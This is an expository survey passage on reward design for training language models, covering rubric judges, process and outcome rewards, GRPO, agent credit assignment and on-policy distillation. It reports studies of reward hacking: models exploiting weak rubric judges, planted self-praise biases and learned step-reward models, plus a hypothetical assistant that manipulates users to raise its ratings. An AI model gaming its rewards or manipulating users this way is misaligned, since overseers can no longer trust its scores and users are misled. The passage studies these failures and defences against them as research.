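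The reward still comes only at the end of the response. But a rubric with ten equally weighted criteria has eleven possible scores instead of two, so it can distinguish between responses that would all have failed a pass-or-fail test.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three more capable models from different companies checked the judges' decisions. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three checkers rejected.

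| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, the model was mostly learning how to get credit it didn't deserve. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge kept improving.

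The judge typically erred by giving credit to a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, left the required claim unstated, or was merely on the right topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. If different models tend to be wrong in the same ways, the three checkers may share some of these errors. However, the checkers agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with one another on similar tests.

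In ordinary training, it is hard to tell which of a judge's biases the model has exploited. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted biases of their own. They added 0.5 to the reward whenever a response had some irrelevant feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. They tested four biases on two sets of tasks, and the model learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight training runs. It started between steps 68 and 478, generally earlier when the feature already tended to appear in good responses. Training with a bias toward self-praise lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4.

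### When the rubric leaves things out

A judge that applies a rubric correctly can still reward the wrong thing. Mahmoud and colleagues asked their three checkers to compare the medical model trained with the strong judge to the original model. The checkers preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged the responses as a whole, without the rubrics.

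On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. The rubrics help explain this pattern, since about 90% of their weight was on things a response should contain, such as facts and disclaimers, and less than 9% was on correctness or on things it should avoid. It is much harder to list all the ways an answer could go wrong than to list what a good one should mention. During training, responses grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. This evidence is correlational, and nobody has yet shown that rebalancing the weights would prevent the decline.

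One response to the problem is to stop training in time, but the training reward keeps rising, so it doesn't show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that requires no outside judge. They had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then calculated the probability it assigned to the same responses without the rubric. This probability rises as the model learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. Its peak was always within 100 steps of the peak in the checkers' scores.

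### Making rubrics harder to exploit

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, changed which criteria count during training. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter model in the usual way and compared scores from GPT-4o-mini, which supplied the reward, with those from a stronger judge on difficult medical questions. The GPT-4o-mini score rose to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell. A model can exploit a fixed rubric by learning a shortcut, such as opening every response with a tidy summary to satisfy "well-organized", because the shortcut earns reward at every step.

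Yang and colleagues therefore ignored a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step. They scored all responses to the same question on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards stayed comparable. In the later part of training, this raised the average score given by the stronger judge by up to 3 points on the medical questions and up to 7 on science questions. Scores still declined, but more slowly. On the science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak when half the criteria were dropped, and 21.5 points when all were kept.

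Random omission works less well when two criteria reward nearly the same thing. If each has an independent 50% chance of being omitted, both are omitted only 25% of the time, and the trick still earns reward the other 75%. Omitting similar criteria together raises the chance that both are absent to 50%, and this improved the results further.

Dropout cannot add a criterion that nobody wrote. A different team, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, look for missing criteria before training begins. In one of their examples, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the response names Paris, so a response that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. Their system searches for such gaps in rounds:

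1. A language model writes a response that meets every criterion but has a serious defect.
2. A judge confirms that the response gets full marks, and a second judge confirms the defect.
3. Another model revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The system accepts the revision if the bad response now scores lower and a reviewer finds that the valid criteria are intact.

It stops after seven rounds, or earlier if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision. The team tested the finished rubrics on nine sets of paired responses where the better one was already known. The rubrics scored the better response higher 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in one attempt. When the sample responses weren't written to fool the rubric, the average was only 72.8%, so much of the gain came from the attacks. Models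 trained with the repaired rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

In the main experiments, the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote the rubrics, attacked them, confirmed the defects and made the repairs. It can catch an error about where Paris is because it can supply the correct location. If it makes the same factual error as the model in training, it has no basis for marking that error as a defect, and the error can survive every round.

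## 2022–2026: rewarding the steps of reasoning or only the final answer

A language model solving a mathematics problem usually writes out its reasoning before the answer. Trainers can reward only the final answer, which a program can check (an *outcome reward*), or score every step of the reasoning (a *process reward*). Process rewards are denser, but someone has to decide what makes a step good.

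### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. For outcome feedback, they had the model write 96 solutions to each training problem, trained it on those that ended in the right number, and repeated this for several rounds. For process feedback, they trained the model to imitate complete solutions written by people.

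At test time, each model again wrote 96 solutions per problem and gave its most common answer. In a second test, a reward model trained on final answers helped choose the solution. People also looked for wrong steps in solutions to 200 problems that each model had answered correctly.

| | Trained on final answers | Trained on written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | 23.5% | 22.3% |
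| The same, with a reward model | 16.6% | 14.8% |
| Faulty reasoning behind right answers | 19.8% | 11.4% |
| The same, with a reward model | 12.4% | 4.4% |

The two models were about equally accurate, and final answers take much less work to provide, at one to four tokens per problem instead of hundreds. But the model trained on final answers more often reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In one solution, it wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still got the right total. The figures for faulty reasoning are rough, because the raters often disagreed. Counting only the solutions in which both raters found an error would lower the 19.8% to 7.9%, and counting those in which at least one did would raise it to 31.7%.

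Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model on step labels. For 1,560 solutions, people marked the first major mistake, if any. Choosing solutions with this reward model reduced faulty reasoning to 3.5%, only slightly better than the 4.4% with the reward model trained on final answers. The final-answer model had apparently learned to judge steps without step labels. Its judgments matched people's step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels used to train it only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a network than working out the answer internally.

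They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. An assistant's bad steps, such as manipulating its users, may raise its satisfaction ratings, and a reward model trained on those ratings would not learn to penalize those steps.

### Choosing among 1,860 solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected far more step labels, using a set of harder, competition-style problems called MATH. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. A model based on GPT-4 learned to predict these labels. To score a solution, the researchers multiplied the model's predicted probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82, but lowering one of them to 0.1 reduces the score to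 0.08.

Lightman and colleagues tested reward models on 500 problems. Another model wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked one. The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for one trained on final answers and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the type of label may not explain the whole difference. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained both kinds of reward model on the same solutions, using labels from the large reward model instead of people. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data.

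They attribute the advantage to credit assignment. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error, so learning that another solution is wrong provides little information. Learning where the first error occurs provides more. If it is equally likely to be in any of 20 steps, its location adds log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits. They also estimate that labeling is 2.6 times as data-efficient when people mainly label solutions that a reward model rates highly but that end in a wrong answer.

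Lightman and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with the earlier DeepMind result to the amount of data. In their experiments too, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels.

However, they never trained the model that wrote the solutions. Their result shows that step labels produce a better judge of existing solutions, but not that the judge's scores make a better reward. Training a model on those scores will push it toward solutions that the judge overrates, as happened with agents trained on frozen reward models in Atari games.

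### Labels from sampled continuations

Step labels from people are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the people with a second language model, which finishes the solution N times from the step in question. The label is then either

soft label = (number of continuations that reach the right answer) / N

or a hard label, which is 1 if at least one continuation gets there and 0 otherwise. If two of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1. Wang, Li and colleagues checked the hard labels against their own judgment of 160 steps. With four continuations, the labels were right 86% of the time. With more continuations they became less accurate, probably because a single lucky recovery is enough to mark a bad step as good.

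They trained a reward model on such labels and used it to give a reward at the end of each step during reinforcement learning. The table shows the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised examples only | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Plus a learned outcome reward | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Plus learned step rewards | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Step rewards therefore improved results by about two points over outcome rewards. Both kinds of reward came from learned models. Wang, Li and colleagues did not include reinforcement learning that checks the answer directly, which later became the usual method.

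### Rewarding progress

A soft label estimates a value, the chance of success from that point on, so it reflects the earlier steps as well as the current one. Suppose a key step raises the chance of a correct answer from 0.2 to 0.9, and the model then restates its result three times. If the reward for each step is its soft label, each restatement adds another 0.9, so the model can collect more reward by repeating itself, much like a robot rewarded for holding a door almost open.

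*Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes to reward the change instead:

reward for a step = P(correct after the step) − P(correct before the step)

The key step now earns 0.7 and the restatements earn nothing. This is potential-based shaping, with the chance of success as the potential, so the ranking of finished solutions doesn't change. Consistent with this, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage function of any policy can serve as an optimal process reward, whereas action values can lead to a worse policy.

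The chance of success depends on which model finishes the solution, and *Rewarding Progress* argues for using a separate one, called the prover. A prover that always succeeds or always fails isn't useful, because it would give every step a reward of 0. When the researchers used predicted progress to guide a search for solutions, the search was over 8% more accurate and 1.5 to 5 times as compute-efficient as with an outcome reward model.

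All these step rewards come from learned judges. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses ordinary code instead. The model builds its solution from ready-made operations, and a program checks each step against the declared types of the operation's inputs and outputs. These checks need no step labels, but they miss steps that have the right types and are still the wrong thing to do.

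### DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model trained mainly with outcome rewards. The clearest demonstration was a preliminary version, R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning without any worked solutions to imitate. Simple rules rewarded the model for a correct final answer, or a program that passed its tests, and for putting its reasoning in the required format. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it began to recheck its work and try other approaches, although it was not rewarded specifically for doing so.

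DeepSeek's researchers had also tried process rewards, and they gave three reasons for setting them aside. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, judging whether a step is correct is hard, since automatic labels were not good enough and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computation and complicates the process. The researchers still thought step scores were useful for choosing among finished solutions, which is compatible with Lightman and colleagues' results.

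### Comparing answers within a group

R1's training used *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in 2024. The standard algorithm before it, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also trains a critic. GRPO saves the memory and computation for the critic by using the average reward of a group of answers as the baseline, as in the first section, and it also divides by the standard deviation. In the notation of Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, the advantage of answer i is

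aᵢ = (rᵢ − r_mean) / r_std

where rᵢ is its reward and r_mean and r_std are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is correct, its advantage is 2.65. Rare successes therefore count for more.

For each token, training maximizes

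min(P · aᵢ, clip(P) · aᵢ) − D

P is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and clip(P) keeps this ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a token from a successful answer more than 20% more likely doesn't increase the objective any further, which limits how much a single batch can change the model. D is a KL penalty, like the one in training from human comparisons.

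As before, a group teaches the model nothing if all its answers have the same reward. For a pass rate p and a group of G answers, the probability of this is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Pass rate | Groups of eight that teach nothing |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 43% |

Pretraining makes the sparse reward usable by raising the pass rate. An increase from 1% to 10% raises the share of useful groups from 8% to 57%.

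But a model can have an average pass rate of 50% without any group containing both right and wrong answers, if it always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) measured how often two Qwen models got every answer in a group wrong. This happened on 42–46% of MATH problems and 79–83% of problems in a harder collection. After one pass through the training problems, these shares had fallen by only 2 to 6 percentage points. The KL penalty still applies to such groups, so the model may even drift back toward its starting point on the problems it most needs to learn.

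### Step scores when every answer fails

Agrawal and colleagues therefore use step scores only where the outcome reward provides no learning signal. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, their method is the same as GRPO. If all answers are wrong, a learned reward model scores each step, and a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps. The advantage is this credit minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation.

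They compared this with ordinary GRPO and with using the product of the step scores as the only reward. The table gives the average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Reward | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Step scores only | 10.0% | 40.9% |
| Step scores only when all answers fail | 27.8% | 43.6% |

The small model trained only on step scores had learned to exploit the reward model used in training. On a set of hard problems, that reward model's step scores rose rapidly while the share of correct answers stayed nearly flat. A different reward model scored the small model's solutions much lower than VeriGate's.

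The gains from the combined method are modest, and more than two-thirds of the small model's gain came from a single test. The method also favors early steps, because it credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps. If a solution has four steps that each score 0.5, their credits are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, so the first step gets four times as much credit as the last although the reward model rated them equally. Still, the results support DeepSeek's concern about learned step rewards, and suggest that these rewards do less harm when they only fill the gaps left by a reliable check.

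### Step credit inside an outcome reward

Sullivan and Koller prove that GRPO gives credit to individual steps whenever several answers begin with the same tokens, although it appears not to. Suppose four of eight answers open with the same sentence, and three of those four are right, while only one of the other four is. The group's mean reward and standard deviation are both 0.5, so right answers have an advantage of 1 and wrong ones −1. The shared sentence therefore has an average advantage of (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5.

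That is the same as having a process reward model score the sentence at 0.75, the share of answers beginning with it that succeeded. GRPO with outcome rewards is therefore equivalent to training with step rewards estimated from sampled continuations, as in *Math-Shepherd*, except that the continuations come from the group itself. The proof assumes one update per batch and a common version of the objective that weights all tokens equally. Sullivan and Koller found that answers often shared openings in real training runs.

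The equivalence adds no information to the outcome reward. It describes, within a single group of answers, the averaging that lets a policy gradient find useful actions. But it did reveal that an opening shared by many answers influences the update more than a rare one, which is a flaw. After Sullivan and Koller corrected for this, their models trained about twice as fast and reached higher accuracy. Once the answers diverge, each token still gets only the reward of its own answer.

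### New abilities or sharper ones

If a model can learn only from answers it already produces, reinforcement learning may just make its good answers more frequent. Yang Yue and colleagues argued this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). They let models try each problem k times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, which has probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ if each attempt independently succeeds with probability p. Models trained by reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models with one attempt, but the base models solved more with hundreds of attempts.

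For example, suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model solves only the first. Training has made the model more reliable but narrowed the range of problems it solves, much like the collapse onto a handful of answers that Dymetman describes.

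Other experiments produced gains that sharpening doesn't easily explain. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Yiyou Sun and colleagues used programming tasks that the starting model failed in every sampled attempt, so an all-or-nothing reward gave it nothing to learn from. They first rewarded it for the share of tests its programs passed, then switched to rewarding only complete success. After a long period with almost no improvement, the model's accuracy rose suddenly to nearly 100% on some of the tasks.

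Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue trained small models from scratch on artificial problems, so they knew exactly what pretraining had covered (*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, 2025). Reinforcement learning increased the number of problems the models could solve within 128 attempts, but only when the training problems were slightly beyond what they could already do. On problems they had mastered, it only made success more reliable. The models could transfer their skills to a new kind of setting only if pretraining had included at least a few examples of it.

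The two positions are closer than they sound, because many small improvements can add up to a new ability. If a solution needs 20 correct choices, as in the hospital corridor example, raising the probability of each from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the chance of a complete solution from one in a million to 12%. A few hundred samples from the original model would almost certainly not have produced that solution. Training with an outcome reward on full-length problems alone can't achieve this improvement, since the model would almost never succeed. The model needs shorter problems first, or rewards for partial success, as in Sun and colleagues' experiment.

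### How much data outcome rewards need

Jia and colleagues asked whether learning from outcome rewards inherently takes much more data. They consider n recorded episodes of H steps each. The learner knows what happened at each step but only the *total* reward, which is between 0 and 1. It picks, from a set 𝓡 of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, the function r̂ whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. Their theorem bounds how wrong r̂ can be about the expected return J of any policy π. With probability at least 1 − δ,

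|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≤ c · H^(3/2) · √(C(π) · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

where c is a constant. The *coverage* C(π) measures how well the recorded episodes represent what π would do:

C(π) = max over s, a of d_π(s, a) / d_data(s, a)

Here d_π(s, a) is the probability that π reaches state s and takes action a there during an episode, and d_data(s, a) is the same probability for the policy that produced the recordings. Once the learner has r̂, it can fill in the missing step rewards and use any method that requires them. To guarantee a good policy, the basic version of the argument requires good coverage of every policy the learner might choose. Under this condition, learning from outcome rewards requires more data than learning from step rewards by at most a factor polynomial in H.

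Earlier analyses had required the recordings to cover whole sequences of actions, which is much harder than covering individual actions. If the hospital robot chose at random between the lift and the ramp for each of the 100 independent deliveries in its shift, a policy that always takes the lift would have a coverage of 1/0.5 = 2 on each delivery. But the probability that the robot took the lift on all 100 deliveries would be only about 1 in 10³⁰.

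The theorem does not help in the corridor with 20 junctions. A robot that flips coins turns correctly at all 20 junctions once in 1,048,576 attempts, so a policy that always turns correctly has a coverage of 1,048,576. Recordings with step rewards would also contain hardly any visits to the last junctions.

A robot that practices with a reward at each junction learns quickly because it doesn't rely on a fixed set of recordings. Once it has learned the first turn, it reaches the second junction twice as often, so its own practice provides the missing coverage. A robot rewarded only at the desk keeps choosing turns at random. The theorem is compatible with the faster learning seen in practice because it concerns how much data is enough once the data covers the right states, and step rewards make those states easier to reach.

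For language models, the coverage condition is hard to meet. If the state is all the text so far, the state before the last token contains all of the answer except that token, so covering every state and action means covering every complete answer the new policy might give. The polynomial factor can also be large. To keep the error bound fixed, the number of recordings n has to grow with H³, so episodes ten times as long require a thousand times as many recordings, although this is an upper limit and fewer may be enough.

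The theorem also defines step rewards more narrowly than Lightman and colleagues do, as the parts that add up to the total reward. If a model earns 1 for a correct final answer and nothing else, its true reward for every earlier step is 0, and revealing those zeros wouldn't help it. People who mark the first wrong step in a proof provide mathematical knowledge that the outcome doesn't contain. The theorem doesn't show that a learner could get this knowledge from final answers.

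### Agents that take a hundred turns

Agents that browse the web or repair software alternate between writing and acting, and each such turn changes what they see next. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, published between January 2024 and July 2026, and compares typical episodes:

| Task | Turns | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school word problems | 1 | 200–800 |
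| Hard competition problems | 1 | 10,000–30,000 or more |
| Using websites (WebArena) | 10–30 | 30,000–100,000 |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench) | 20–100 or more | 100,000–500,000 or more |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 50–100 or more | 200,000–1,000,000 |

With one reward for the whole episode, a wrong command on the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sensible turns after it. Zhang cites one experiment in which agents trained this way fell into repetitive, safe behavior.

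Sampled continuations are harder to use with agents. To sample eight continuations of a mathematical solution from its fifth step, a trainer only has to give the model the same text each time. With an agent, the trainer would also have to restore every file, web page and database to its state at that step. Judging single turns is hard too, since whether a search was a good idea depends on what it finds.

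Researchers have tried several ways around this:

- AgentPRM trains a critic with the temporal-difference rule, so it learns from each turn's successor without rerunning anything. Its developers report that it is eight times as sample-efficient as sampling continuations.
- Turn-PPO treats a whole turn as one action and estimates an advantage for each turn.
- A method from Wei and colleagues checks turns by program where possible, for example when the agent runs code, and has a language model judge the others.
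- HCAPO has a language model read the finished episode and work out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

Methods like HCAPO need little computation because they don't rerun the episode. But they rely on a language model's guess about what would have happened otherwise, and knowing that an episode succeeded doesn't show whether a given turn helped or the agent was lucky. Zhang argues for treating such scores as predictions until they have been checked against real reruns.

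The survey also proves that a log of what an agent did may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. For example, suppose the hospital robot can take the lift or the ramp. A sensor tells it which routes are open, but the log doesn't record the reading. The log shows that the robot took the lift on half the days and the ramp on the other half, and that it always arrived. At least two situations fit this log:

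- The lift always works, but the ramp is blocked on half the days. The robot takes the lift on those days and the ramp on the others.
- The ramp is always clear, but the lift is out of order on half the days. The robot takes the ramp on those days and the lift on the others.

In the first situation, always taking the lift would succeed every time and always taking the ramp would succeed only half the time, so the lift's effect on the chance of success is +1/2. In the second situation, the effect is −1/2. The logs are identical, so no method that uses only the log can distinguish the two situations, however many days the log covers.

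This happens because something missing from the log influenced both the robot's choice and the result. If the log contains everything the agent observed, and the agent chooses partly at random, it will sometimes act differently after observing the same thing, and comparing the results gives a fair estimate. Trainers can arrange this for a model that practices by itself, as long as they record its full input. It is harder with logs of people at work, who often act on things they never write down. The survey proves that if a trainer can restore the exact situation, trying both actions from there and averaging the difference in results gives an unbiased estimate of the action's effect. That estimate applies to the alternative action chosen for comparison and the chosen way of continuing the episode.

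## 2023–2026: teachers that score every token

Rerunning an episode from every step to find out which steps helped takes a lot of compute. If a more capable model already exists, its output probabilities provide feedback on every token with less compute. In *distillation*, a student model learns to match a teacher model's probabilities. Usually the teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them. This is behavior cloning, so the student gets no practice at recovering from mistakes that the teacher doesn't make. In 2023, Rishabh Agarwal, Yuxian Gu and their respective colleagues had the student write the answers and the teacher score them. This method, *on-policy distillation*, applies the idea behind DAgger to language models.

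### Turning probabilities into rewards

Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an article from October 2025, describes a simple version:

1. The student writes an answer.
2. The trainer runs the teacher on the prompt and the student's answer, which gives the teacher's probability for each token.
3. Each token's reward is the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
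4. A policy-gradient update makes tokens with positive rewards more likely and tokens with negative rewards less likely.

Step 2 takes little compute because the teacher generates no text and can process all the tokens at once. The student also doesn't have to finish the answer, since no reward depends on how it ends.

In symbols, the reward for the token yₜ is

rₜ = log π_T(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) − log π_S(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

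where π_T is the teacher, π_S is the student and x is the prompt. Because the student chooses the tokens, the average reward at any point is minus the *reverse KL divergence*:

KL(π_S ‖ π_T) = Σ π_S(v) log[π_S(v) / π_T(v)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. A student that maximizes its reward therefore moves toward the teacher.

Suppose a student is writing directions to a hospital ward and has got as far as "take the", with only three possible next tokens.

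| Next token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| lift | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.10 |
| ramp | 0.3 | 0.7 | +0.85 |
| stairs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The average reward is 0.6 × (−1.10) + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0, or about −0.40, so the reverse KL divergence is about 0.40. If the student writes "lift", the update makes "lift" less likely at this point, regardless of how the answer ends. Under GRPO, "lift" would get the same credit as every other token in the answer.

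The *forward* KL divergence weights the same comparison by the teacher's probabilities: 0.2 × (−1.10) + 0.7 × 0.85, or about 0.37. It is large when the student gives a low probability to something the teacher would often write, while the reverse divergence is large when the student often writes something the teacher wouldn't. A student that gives "ramp" a probability near zero will hardly ever write it, so it can't learn "ramp" from rewards on its own tokens. Trainers therefore often start with some ordinary cloning.

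Thinking Machines Lab's article includes a question about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the answer is 0 because they melt. The student treated it as pure arithmetic. A much larger teacher's scores penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the reasoning before it.

### What the speed comparison leaves out

The developers of Alibaba's Qwen3 models used on-policy distillation to train a small model on reasoning. Thinking Machines Lab quote these results from the Qwen3 technical report, where both kinds of training began after ordinary distillation:

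| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond (science) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Plus on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Distillation therefore gave better results with a tenth of the computation. However, the teacher in this comparison had abilities that the student would otherwise have had to discover. To compare the methods from the same starting point, Thinking Machines Lab first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model by reinforcement learning on mathematics, which took 70 steps. The trained model then served as the teacher for a fresh copy of the base model, which reached the teacher's level in fewer than ten steps. Thinking Machines Lab reported that distillation took 7 to 10 times fewer steps and 50 to 100 times less computation, partly because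 it also worked with shorter answers and smaller batches.

They even got close to the teacher's accuracy by training the student on 5,120 attempts at a single problem. Reinforcement learning on one problem often leads a model to memorize the final answer. The teacher's probabilities contain much more information than the answer, so the student could keep learning from the same problem.

The ten distillation steps depended on the 70 steps that had trained the teacher. The matched test only produced a second copy of that teacher, so distillation would have saved no computation for someone who wanted just one model. Thinking Machines Lab similarly argues that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation searching for good strategies, and that distillation is a shortcut once the search is over. Distillation does save computation when one teacher trains many students, or when the student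 is smaller than the teacher and would search less efficiently.

The second case also matters when problems with checkable answers are scarce. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*, studied which model to train on them. They trained an 8-billion-parameter teacher on the problems by reinforcement learning, then distilled it into a 1.7-billion-parameter student. The student scored 79.3% on MATH and 25.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 75.9% and 19.8% when it was trained directly on the problems by reinforcement learning. Without the teacher's reinforcement learning, the student's MATH score was 7.8 points lower, below that of direct training. The methods ranked in the same order for a Llama model and for programming. A larger model can find more of the successes that make a sparse reward informative, and the student can then learn from those successes through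 the teacher's token scores.

### When a better teacher doesn't help

A teacher with higher test scores isn't always a better one. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared two teachers for R1-Distill-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same model after reinforcement learning. The other, R1-Distill-7B, was a larger model also trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and it scored slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. Distillation from JustRL-1.5B closed more than 80% of the gap between student and teacher, while distillation from R1-Distill-7B brought no improvement.

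Li and colleagues then used JustRL-1.5B as the student. When the teacher was R1-Distill-1.5B, the same model before reinforcement learning, the student's score fell almost exactly to the teacher's. It fell to about the same level when the teacher was R1-Distill-7B, even though this teacher had scored higher than the student. Li and colleagues conclude that the two R1-Distill models assign nearly the same probabilities to the student's text, so the student could learn nothing new from the larger one.

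A low reverse KL divergence always means that the teacher assigns high probability to the behavior, which is why Thinking Machines Lab calls it "unhackable". But the divergence doesn't measure success at the task, so JustRL-1.5B could earn more reward by getting worse at mathematics.

The same pull toward an earlier version can help restore abilities that training has damaged. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and general conversations. The model's score on questions about the documents rose from 18% to 36%, but its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 79%. The lab then used the original Qwen3-8B as a teacher on general conversation prompts. The instruction-following score recovered to 83%, and the document score rose further, to 41%.

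Long answers also make the teacher's scores less reliable. Li and colleagues cut off the student's answers at various points and had the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens, the teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's, but after 16,000 it was only 2 points higher. By then the text was so unlike the teacher's own writing that the teacher's probabilities were a poor guide to what should come next. Training worked best with answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. With 15,000, it became unstable, and the instability spread from the end of the answers toward the beginning.

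### A model as its own teacher

The developers of the most capable models have no better model to learn from. In January 2026, three groups proposed that a model could teach itself if the teacher's prompt contained *privileged information*, such as a worked solution, that the student's prompt lacked. If c is that information, training minimizes

E[ Σₜ D( π(· | x, c, y₁…yₜ₋₁), π(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ) ]

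where D is a measure of difference such as the forward or reverse KL divergence, and the average is over answers the student writes. Both terms come from the same network π, but each update treats the first as fixed. The method depends on the model being better at following a solution than at finding one.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher reference solutions to mathematics problems. The teacher's prompt also includes an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, though the teacher only scores the student's tokens. The table shows average accuracy on three sets of competition problems for Qwen3 models of different sizes.

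| Training | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.1% | 61.2% | 61.8% |
| Imitating the solutions | 35.8% | 58.6% | 59.8% |
| GRPO | 37.7% | 62.7% | 64.0% |
| Self-distillation | 43.4% | 63.6% | 64.8% |

The last two rows give the best results during training. After 100 steps, self-distillation scored 42.5%, 61.4% and 63.4%, so it still beat GRPO's best result only on the smallest model. But it needed much less compute, using one attempt of 1,024 tokens per problem while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000. More than half of GRPO's batches also provided no learning signal, because all the answers to a problem received the same reward.

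Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, gave the teacher feedback on the student's attempt, such as an error message from a program, and one of the student's own successful attempts at the same problem if there was one. In their example, the student has to write a function that returns the numbers from 1 to n, and it writes `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in the prompt, the model's probabilities fall for the tokens that set the end of the range and stay about the same elsewhere, even though the feedback doesn't identify the faulty tokens.

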